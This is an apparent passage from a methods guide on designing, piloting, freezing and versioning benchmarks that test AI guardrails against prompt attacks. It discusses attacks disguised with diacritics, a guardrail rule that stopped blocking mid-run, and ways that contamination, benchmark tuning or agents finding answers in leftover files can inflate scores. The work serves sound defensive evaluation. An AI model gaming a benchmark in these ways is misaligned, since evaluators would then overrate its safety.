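Another useful control is to repeat an earlier measurement. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) did this in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which tested language models, not guardrails, on Greek reasoning questions. In the new run, 1.1% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 24% before. Rescoring the old outputs gave 24.1%, so the scoring program hadn't caused the difference. A default setting had switched off the model's reasoning, and four processors had measured the wrong condition for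 four hours without producing an error message.

### A check for each flaw

| Flaw | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate prompts | Count exact and near-duplicates, and resend some prompts | Many copies, or different verdicts on the same text |
| Lenient abstention scoring | Tabulate every outcome by label, including missing verdicts | The counts don't add up to the number of prompts sent |
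| Under-specified scope | Ask people to relabel prompts using only the written scope | They disagree with each other or with the stored labels |
| Incomplete provenance | Trace each pilot row to its source and each verdict to its settings | The source is missing or doesn't support the label |

#### Duplicates and repeated inputs

The duplicate count has to cover the whole benchmark, because a small sample rarely contains both copies of a prompt. If testers draw 200 of 5,000 prompts at random, the chance of drawing both members of a given pair is about 0.04 × 0.04, or one in 625. The full count takes little effort. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared every pair of prompts and found eight near-duplicate pairs split between its training, calibration and evaluation data. The researchers disclosed the pairs but did not recompute the results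 without them, so their effect is unknown, though eight pairs are unlikely to matter much.

Resending prompts shows whether the guardrail changes during the run, as CASCADE did when its main rule stopped blocking after the first 48 requests. A 200-record pilot that started the same way, with about 140 attacks, would have given a misleading recall of roughly 17%, counting only blocks, compared with 0.8% over the full run. Resending a few of the blocked attacks at the end of the pilot would have exposed the change.

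#### Outcomes

Adding up the outcomes is the quickest way to find missing cases. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a self-audit of language-model outputs, covered 209 combinations of model and prompt. Each should have produced three outputs, for a total of 627, but 70 were missing. A model that had failed on a prompt once was more likely to fail on it again, so the remaining outputs were slightly biased towards models that finish their replies.

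Testers should also check that every outcome can occur. The same audit had a rule for deciding whether a result had stabilised after several runs. At the last run, the rule compared the average with itself, so "did not stabilise" could never occur.

The table should also record the cause of each outcome. *Carolina Guide* (2026) reports a 30-query test of the guardrail on the university chatbot of that name. The chatbot declined one out-of-scope question because its search found no documents, not because the guardrail stopped it. The developers excluded this case and reported a recall of 12 out of 14, or 86%. Counting it as a success would have raised recall by only one point, but in a benchmark with many such questions, counting refusals the guardrail didn't cause could overstate its recall by much more.

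#### Blind relabelling

The people doing the scope check should see the prompt and the written scope, but not the stored label or any guardrail's verdict. If two careful people disagree, the scope probably needs another rule.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) used AI reviewers for a similar check on a benchmark of workplace agents, not guardrails. The two reviewers agreed on 220 of 225 judgements about what the rules required. But when the evidence needed for a decision was hidden, they agreed on a single correct response for only 9 of 28 tasks. An agent might reasonably refuse, ask for clarification or pass the request to someone else, and the benchmark accepts more than one of these.

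High agreement on a small sample does not rule out substantial disagreement across the full benchmark. In *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models' understanding of industrial machines, blind checks of 20 items reproduced 19 of the stored answers. With a sample this small, blind checks of the whole benchmark could still fail to reproduce as many as about 24% of the answers.

#### Sources

To test provenance, someone who didn't build the benchmark should try to find the source of each pilot row and decide whether it supports the label. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) makes this easier for 142 questions about Australian clinical rules by providing a link to each question's source, an access date and the exact sentence that supports the answer. A program fetches the sources again and checks that the sentences are still there.

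One answer in the answer key came from a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had superseded. Checking that the source contains the quoted sentence can't detect this, because the old document still contains it. Of the 28 language models tested, 19 gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while 8 gave the outdated rule and were marked right.

When most systems give the same answer and it is marked wrong, testers should check the label, but they shouldn't assume the systems are right. On a question about a vaccine recommendation, 25 of the 28 models gave the same outdated rule, and the benchmark's answer was correct.

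Testers also need to trace the settings. Berriche and colleagues found that CyberMetric, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks they audited, has one prompt in its documentation and a different one in its evaluation code. Testers would notice the difference by comparing the documentation with an input saved during a pilot run.

### Trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is a program that ignores the content of the prompt. Suppose 140 of the 200 pilot prompts are attacks and 60 are harmless:

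| Program | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 70.0% | 82.4% |
| Allows everything | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Always abstains, with abstentions credited as correct | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Always abstains, with strict scoring | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A high score for either of the first two programs means that one class is too rare or that the measure hardly penalises errors on it. If a program that always abstains scores well where a decision was required, the rule for scoring abstentions is lenient. It is also a warning sign if testers can't calculate a score for this program because they drop abstentions.

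Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a program that always gives the most common answer to their logic questions would score 67%, because 891 of the 1,326 questions have that answer. They therefore average the scores for the three possible answers, which gives the program 33%.

A real defence can resemble a trivial baseline. Singh and Srinivasa saw no harm from attacks when a strict sandbox cut off the agent's network access. But the sandbox also blocked legitimate uploads, so the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the pilot and 12 of 24 in the larger test.

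Harmless prompts help show whether a guardrail blocks attacks because it recognises them. Zhang and colleagues found that WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 attacks disguised with extra marks on the letters, but it also blocked 45 of 100 harmless prompts in plain text. The 25 blocks are therefore poor evidence that it recognised any of the attacks.

Slightly less trivial baselines use one superficial feature of a prompt, such as its length or the wrapper around it. Zhang and colleagues compared each guardrail with rules that block the same number of prompts, picking either the longest or the shortest. In the three disguises reported, the gap between Llama Guard 3's block rates on harmful and harmless prompts was 14 to 32 percentage points larger than the best length rule's, so length alone can't explain those results.

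A simple trained classifier is a harder baseline to beat. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), small classifiers matched or beat some much larger guardrails, even on datasets that were new to the classifiers. The paper suggests that large guardrails may have no advantage, or that the available data may be too limited to reveal one. If a simple classifier matches the leading product in a pilot, testers should look for harder or more varied prompts before ranking the guardrails.

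### Testing and repairing the scorer

Researchers have also found large faults in the programs that score replies. The examples below come from tests of agents and language models rather than guardrails, but a guardrail's parser can fail in similar ways.

#### Counterexamples for DeputyBench

DeputyBench places agents in a simulated company and pairs each forbidden request with a similar permitted one. Its first scorer did not check for harm on 121 of the 188 permitted requests, so an agent could finish one of those tasks, then do something forbidden and still pass.

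Zhao and Lin had a separate AI agent write 541 counterexamples, which are invented runs with a known correct score. They used 257 to revise the scorer and hid the other 284 from the AI agent making the revisions. The table shows how many hidden cases each version of the scorer scored correctly.

| Type of counterexample | Cases | First scorer | Revised scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action after the task is complete | 47 | 4 | 41 |
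| Disclosure through another route | 68 | 54 | 64 |
| Change in the facts that give permission | 110 | 61 | 102 |
| Legitimate but unexpected action | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Total** | **284** | **178** | **266** |

The revised scorer gets 94% of the hidden cases right, up from 63%, but it still misses 12 of the 170 harmful ones. When Zhao and Lin rescored all 20,022 saved runs, the decision about harm changed in only 86, or 0.4%. The effect was small because the counterexamples target weaknesses that seldom affect real runs. They help find faults but don't measure how common those faults are.

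#### Correct answers in the wrong words

AusClinBench asks each question twice, once alone and once with the relevant rule. In an early version, the scorer marked 168 of 3,042 model-question pairs wrong both times. Epstein read most of the questions behind these failures and found that the models had often given the right answer in different words. For example, the scorer rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key had an underscore between "entire" and "limb".

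Epstein rewrote the questions as multiple choice and ran every model on them again. After the main round of repairs, to nine questions, the number of combinations that were wrong both times fell to 77 of 3,072. Failures on the nine repaired questions fell from 107 to 16. The other 61 failures stayed the same because nobody had rerun the questions that produced them.

Not all of the 91 lost failures were scoring errors, because choosing an answer from a list is also easier than producing one. The data can't separate this effect from the scoring errors. A program that ignores differences in capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles would have corrected only 25 of the 107. Most of the others were paraphrases that a person would have to judge. Testers who want to measure only the scoring error should have people regrade the saved answers before changing the questions.

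Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a scorer that took the last option mentioned in a reply as the model's answer. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer could record one of the rejected options instead. On one set of questions, this error gave their own model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points. A guardrail parser that searches an explanation for the word "safe" could make the same mistake.

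#### An instruction that changes the behaviour

Moon tested whether language models follow a stated rule about when to abstain. A pilot on 80 separate questions showed that a line naming "I abstain" as a possible reply raised abstention in three models. Moon therefore left that line out of the main test and studied its effect separately. The full study confirmed that the line had a large effect, whereas raising the confidence threshold in the rule from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point. Without the pilot, Moon could have included the line in the main test and mistaken its effect for obedience to the rule.

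### What a small pilot misses

Suppose a fault affects a share p of cases. The chance that n independent cases contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the result is

95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

A fault that appears in none of the pilot's 200 cases could still affect up to 1.5% of a benchmark with the same mix of sources, or 75 of its 5,000 prompts. For a single source with 20 pilot prompts, the limit is about 15%. Near-duplicates also raise the limit. If the 200 prompts form 50 groups whose members always behave alike, they count as only 50 prompts, and the limit is 6%. These limits also assume that the people reading the cases would recognise the fault.

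*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, shows how easily a pilot can miss a rare label. The researchers had required all four labels to appear at least once in the pilot's 102 judgements. In the main study, the rarest label made up 0.71% of judgements. At that rate, a pilot of 102 judgements would miss that label almost half the time, and it would need about 420 to have a 95% chance of including it.

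People can't read thousands of rows in a pilot, but programs can apply some checks to every case. Testers should therefore keep counting, during the main run, missing verdicts, unreadable outputs and repeated prompts that get different verdicts.

### Repairs made after seeing the scores

Repairs to a benchmark can favour one product even if each repair is correct. Suppose the parser fails to read ten correct verdicts from each of two guardrails in the pilot, for different reasons. If the testers examine only guardrail A's outputs and fix its formatting problem, A's score rises by five percentage points while B's stays the same.

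Zhao and Lin's repairs carried a similar risk. An independent review of 53 failed runs by two models, GPT 6.1 Sol and Gemini 4, attributed 35 to faulty tasks, mostly because the agent had no way to look up an approval amount or limit. After the repairs, three models completed the affected tasks in 45 of 48 runs. The repairs were justified, since no agent could have found the missing information, but the review may have missed faults that affected only other models.

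Changing the pass threshold can also alter the conclusion. Epstein had planned to test whether the best model's accuracy was clearly above or below 90%, but raised the threshold to 95% after seeing results. The reason was clinical, and the paper discloses the change. In the current version, the best model's 95% range is 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result is inconclusive at either threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* also discloses a late change. After an early look at the scores, its researchers counted a defence's alarms over eight test conditions instead of nine, and they report both counts.

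Testers can limit these risks by keeping pilot prompts out of the final score. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) used its pilot to find faults and choose comparisons, then left the pilot results out of the main counts. Testers should also exclude near-duplicates of the pilot prompts, since a repair that works for a pilot prompt will probably work for its near-duplicates.

A repair also needs testing on new cases. One of Singh and Srinivasa's rules allowed an upload only if it exactly matched an approved text. It blocked both attacks but rejected two harmless uploads because their formatting differed. A version that ignored such differences accepted both harmless uploads and still blocked both attacks. This is encouraging, but the second test had only four runs and used the same pair of tasks that had exposed the problem.

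After any repair, testers should rescore every system, including those whose results looked right, and rerun them all if the saved outputs aren't enough. *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive agents, gives each repaired task a new version and discards all earlier runs on it. In Epstein's reruns, every model's score on the questions alone rose, but by amounts ranging from 0.3 to 4.8 points, so comparing one model's new score with another's old one would have been unfair.

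Finally, testers should log every change with the date, the reason and the scores they had already seen, and then repeat the pilot checks. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) documents five silent faults in its own software for checking benchmarks, one of which the researchers introduced while repairing another part. They recommend publishing such a log beside the results. Moon's log links its entries with cryptographic hashes, which makes later edits easier to detect. But only one entry has a timestamp from an outside service, so readers have to trust Moon's record for the order of the earlier steps.

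## Freezing a set of unique prompts

After the pilot, testers can freeze the benchmark, which means they stop changing its prompts, labels and scoring rules before they run the guardrails whose scores they will publish. Any faults left in the set will stay there, so testers have to clean it before freezing it.

### The procedure

1. Make a normalised copy of each prompt, in lower case and with single spaces. Use this copy only for comparison, because an attack may depend on odd capitals or spacing in the original.
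2. Remove exact copies. If two copies have different labels, set the prompt aside for relabelling.
3. Group near-duplicates, and put versions derived from the same source prompt in the same group.
4. Keep one prompt per group, chosen at random or by a rule set in advance. Alternatively, keep them all and weight the group as one prompt.
5. Have people label the prompts under the written scope, without seeing any guardrail's verdict.
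6. Remove the cases on which careful labellers still disagree, or mark them and score them separately.
7. Write a manifest, which is a list of every file and setting the measurement depends on, with a hash for each file.
8. Hash the manifest and lodge that hash with an outside service that records the date.
9. Run the guardrails, and reject any run that used a file with a different hash.

Someone should read each group between steps 3 and 4 and split any group whose prompts need different verdicts, because an attack and a harmless question can have nearly the same wording.

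The manifest should cover the prompts, labels, scope, decision convention, retry rule, parser, scoring code, and each guardrail's version and threshold. It should also list the records the testers removed and why, so that outsiders can put them back and recompute the scores.

An invented benchmark of 500 rows shrinks like this:

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the rows | – | 500 |
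| Remove exact copies | 60 | 440 |
| Keep one prompt per group | 60 | 380 |
| Remove ambiguous cases | 20 | 360 |

Of the remaining 360 prompts, 180 are harmful. If a guardrail blocks 162 of them, its recall is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points.

### The price of uniqueness

The exact copies in the original 500 rows added almost no information, so counting them makes the results look more precise than they are. If 250 of the rows were harmful, the usual formula would give a margin of 3.7 points.

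Near-duplicates add some precision. Suppose 30 of the 180 harmful prompts each had one rewording, and the correlation between a guardrail's results on the two wordings was 0.5. Keeping both versions at half weight would make the set as precise as about 188 independent prompts, and the margin of error would shrink from 4.4 points to 4.3. Testers who want a much smaller margin need new requests. Halving the 4.4-point margin would take 720 distinct harmful prompts, four times as many.

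With only 180 prompts, guardrails that perform similarly are hard to rank. For example, guardrail A might block 162 prompts and guardrail B 167. If they differ on nine prompts and B is right on seven of them, B looks better. But two equally good guardrails would show a split at least this uneven in nine disagreements about 18% of the time.

Removing ambiguous cases makes the benchmark easier than real traffic. A guardrail that is right on 324 of 360 clear cases has an accuracy of 90%. With 20 ambiguous cases included, its accuracy would be between 85.3% and 90.5%, depending on how the testers labeled them. If the testers mark ambiguous cases instead of deleting them, they can publish both the score on the clear cases and the range for the full set.

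### When to keep paraphrases

Paraphrases left out of the main set can still serve as a separate test of consistency. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, recommend deciding before scoring how to alter the items, for example with new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause. Testers then report scores on the original and altered items separately, with margins of error. A gap larger than chance would explain is evidence, but not proof, that a system has learned a familiar pattern instead of the skill under test.

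Suppose the testers write four rewordings for each of 60 harmful requests:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Original prompts blocked | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Rewordings blocked | 180 of 240 (75%) |
| Requests blocked in all five wordings | 33 of 60 (55%) |

An attacker who tries all five wordings would succeed with 45% of the requests, and the 90% recall on the original prompts doesn't measure this. The rewordings still shouldn't count as ordinary rows in the main score. If the testers added them to the 180 harmful prompts, the 60 reworded requests would supply 300 of the 420 rows, and recall would fall from 90% to 81.4%.

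Each rewording also needs its own label check, since changing one word can reverse the correct verdict.

### What a hash proves

SHA-256, the usual hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so a file that matches the published hash is identical to the original, byte for byte. If the benchmark is stored as one file, a match also confirms that the prompts are in the same order, which matters for a guardrail like CASCADE, whose verdicts changed during the run.

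A matching hash shows that two copies of a dataset are the same, but not that the prompts are unique or the labels correct. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş published a hash for the CASCADE corpus so that anyone can confirm they have the same 5,000 records, but only 3,649 of the texts are distinct.

A hash of the code may not capture its settings either. Environment variables, which are set outside the code, can override both of CASCADE's thresholds, so a manifest needs to record the values used. Even with every setting recorded, a run may not be repeatable. The auditors recorded the exact version of the Llama 3 model and set its temperature to 0, which should minimise random variation, but the model still gave different verdicts on some identical texts.

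A hash does not show when someone made the prompt file or how many others they made. Testers could freeze five sets of prompts, run a guardrail on all of them and publish only the hash of the set on which it scored best. Registering the hash with an outside service before the first run makes this harder, provided that the testers must account for every set they register.

#### A hash without its file

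A hash is of little use without a byte-exact copy of the original file. Moon froze and hashed the design of the study on stated scoring rules before the main run, but kept only the hash. The surviving design documents can't be matched to it. A changed line ending would cause a mismatch just as a rewritten hypothesis would, so the mismatch doesn't show whether the design itself changed. Readers therefore can't check that the design they see is the one Moon froze.

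Moon states that no logged change affected the measures, hypotheses or statistics. The record's only outside timestamp shows that the plan existed before anyone graded the outputs. However, the outputs already existed by then, including some from which results could be read directly.

Moon later rebuilt the archive in a new software environment, and every results file, table and figure came out byte-identical. This is good evidence that the published numbers follow from the saved outputs, though it can't replace the missing design file. Saving a read-only copy of each hashed file in two places would prevent such a loss.

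### Know2Guess

The same practice can extend to an entire evaluation. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models rather than guardrails, measuring whether they answer questions that have answers and abstain on those that don't. It uses 960 answerable questions from public datasets and 240 unanswerable ones generated from templates, such as questions about invented people and events.

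They used 120 of the 1,200 questions to settle the prompts, the parser and the grading rules. Before scoring the other 1,080, they hashed the data, the model and prompt settings, the list of planned experiments, and the code for building the questions, running the models, grading the replies and calculating the results. They accepted a run only if its dataset had the right hash and its outputs covered exactly the 1,080 test questions. When a technical fault affected part of a run, they discarded the partial output and restarted from the first question.

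Fixing the prompt wording in advance was important. Llama-3-8B handled 35.5% of the questions correctly with the standard prompt and 44.4% with a more compact one, while Qwen2.5-3B scored about 38% with either. Had the researchers chosen the wording after seeing the scores, they could have moved Llama-3-8B ahead of Qwen2.5-3B.

The raw outputs are also fixed, so the researchers could grade the same outputs with two parsers. The strict parser never counts a badly formatted reply as a successful abstention. Switching to the more forgiving parser changed the score of only one of the nine models, from 8.3% to 12.9%.

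Hashing did not remove the benchmark's other weaknesses. Given one question of each kind, a simple classifier that looks only at words and letter sequences could tell which was which 98% of the time, partly because words such as "observatory" and "festival" were typical of the unanswerable ones. As with CASCADE's wrappers, a system might do well by recognising how the researchers built the questions. Meng and colleagues report this and warn against reading a high abstention rate as evidence of self-knowledge.

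Their duplicate checks found no repeated unanswerable questions and no unanswerable question that closely matched an answerable one. They do not report a search for near-duplicates among the unanswerable questions, where the templates make them most likely. The margins of error come from resampling individual questions, which treats questions from the same template as independent.

The published counts also contain a small error. For two models, outcomes that shouldn't overlap add up to 1,086 and 1,084 instead of 1,080, probably because the scoring program counts some unreadable replies to unanswerable questions twice. The error doesn't affect the headline scores, but it shows that a scoring program can still be wrong after it is frozen.

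### Correcting a frozen set

Users will find mistakes in any benchmark after its release. If the testers edit the file without announcing it, two people can unknowingly run different versions and get scores that aren't comparable. Leaving the mistakes in would affect every future score.

The solution is to leave version 1.0 untouched and publish the corrected set as version 1.1, with its own hash and a changelog that lists each altered record and the reason for the change. For future releases, Meng and colleagues recommend permanent tags, a changelog and separate leaderboards for datasets with different hashes. They don't report having corrected a release yet.

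The testers then need to rescore every guardrail, as they do after repairs that follow a pilot. Suppose guardrail A blocked 162 of the 180 prompts labeled harmful in version 1.0, and guardrail B blocked 160. A user then shows that six of the 180 are harmless, and both guardrails had allowed all six.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A's recall | 162 of 180 (90.0%) | 162 of 174 (93.1%) |
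| B's recall | 160 of 180 (88.9%) | 160 of 174 (92.0%) |

Neither guardrail has changed, but both scores rise by about three points. If only B's developer asked for a new score, a leaderboard would show B at 92.0% and A at 90.0%, which reverses their order.

When a prompt changes, the originally tested versions of some commercial guardrails may no longer be available to rerun. Their old scores should then stay with version 1.0 of the benchmark. Releasing corrections together, perhaps twice a year, keeps the number of benchmark versions manageable.

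### Public sets, leaks and tuning

The main objection to a frozen public set is that developers can train on it, even unintentionally. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, and the copies end up in training data. They cite an experiment in which some language models were up to 13% less accurate on a private counterpart of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, than on GSM8K itself.

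Developers can also tune a guardrail to the benchmark without training on any of its prompts, by testing many versions and keeping the one that scores best. If 20 versions all had a true recall of 90% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 94% on the 180 harmful prompts by luck. Versions of one product tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but it grows with the number of versions tested.

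There are three main alternatives, and each gives something up:

| Design | Protection | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private set | Developers can't read the prompts | Outsiders can't check the prompts or labels |
| Refreshed set | Guardrails can't have trained on the newest prompts | Scores from different releases aren't directly comparable |
| Contamination-resistant format | Developers can run the test but can't read it | Nobody outside can inspect the prompts, and not every guardrail can take the test |

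#### Private sets

If the set is private, a trusted host runs the tests. The prompts can stay the same for years, so scores remain comparable, but users have to trust that the host removed duplicates and checked the labels. Some benchmarks combine the two approaches. FORTRESS, for example, keeps part of its set private.

Al-Lawati and colleagues add that private testing limits how often developers can measure their systems and puts open-source projects at a disadvantage. Companies with proprietary models are often unwilling to share the weights with the benchmark's host. If the host sends the prompts to the company's servers, the company receives the private set. Many commercial guardrails are available only through the company's servers.

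Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways in which contamination can raise a score, and argue that keeping the test set private prevents only one of them, direct exposure to the test items. A system may have trained on the documents from which the testers wrote the items, on later reports that reveal the answers, or on many items with the same pattern. An agent may also find the answers during the test, for example in a leftover file. Angulo and colleagues applied these categories to published evaluation documents and found none that addressed all five, though their two coders often disagreed about when a category applied (median κ = 0.21).

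A guardrail should recognise a well-known jailbreak template if real attackers reuse it. Familiarity with the template becomes a problem when the score is supposed to measure performance on unfamiliar attacks. Even with a private set, a developer can still tune a guardrail by submitting 20 versions and keeping the one that happens to score highest, so the host needs to limit submissions.

#### Refreshed sets

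Testers can instead publish new prompts at regular intervals. Everyone can inspect them, and a guardrail finished before the release can't have been trained on them. But this protection is brief, and writing and labelling new prompts takes a lot of work.

The larger drawback of changing the prompts is that scores from different releases of the benchmark become harder to compare. If a guardrail's recall falls from 90% on one release to 84% on the next, the new prompts may just be harder. The testers can estimate the difference in difficulty by running several unchanged guardrails on both releases. They should choose guardrails finished before the older release became public, since later ones may have an unfair advantage on it. Such guardrails become harder to find each year as companies withdraw old versions.

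#### Contamination-resistant formats

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing a benchmark in a form that models can use but not learn from. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate numbers, called a key-value cache, and uses them to generate its reply. Ordinary training needs the text itself, because the model learns by predicting the next word fragment. The testers would therefore release the cache and one further set of internal numbers instead of the text. Each model has its own internal format, so evaluators would have to translate these numbers into the format of the model under test.

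The proposal relies on earlier experiments in transferring internal representations between models, not on a trial of a finished benchmark. Translation errors could change the scores, and outsiders couldn't read the prompts to find out why. The caches are also large, at 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B, or about 350 megabytes after heavy compression. The format doesn't suit conversations or agents, whose later inputs depend on earlier outputs. Attackers can also recover text from the caches of some older model designs, though this is much less effective against many current ones.

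The format suits guardrails particularly badly because pattern lists need text, as do commercial services that don't give customers access to their models. The format may not prevent learning either. A guardrail needs to learn only "allow" or "block", so a developer could train a small classifier on the released numbers and their public labels without seeing a prompt.

#### Combining public and private sets

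Meng and colleagues suggest a more practical approach that combines a public set, used for development and auditing, with a hidden test set. A trusted host would refresh the hidden set from recent sources and publish it after a delay. Reports would keep the public and hidden results separate. If the host publishes the hidden set's hash before the first run, outsiders can later confirm that the released prompts are the ones the host used and check them for duplicates and wrong labels.

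To tell a leak from a difference in difficulty, the testers should draw both sets at random from the same pool, keeping each lineage group within one set. But dividing one pool makes each set smaller. Splitting the 360 cases of the worked example equally would leave 90 harmful prompts in each half. At 90% recall, each half would have a margin of error of 6.2 points, and a leak would have to raise the public score by almost nine points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.
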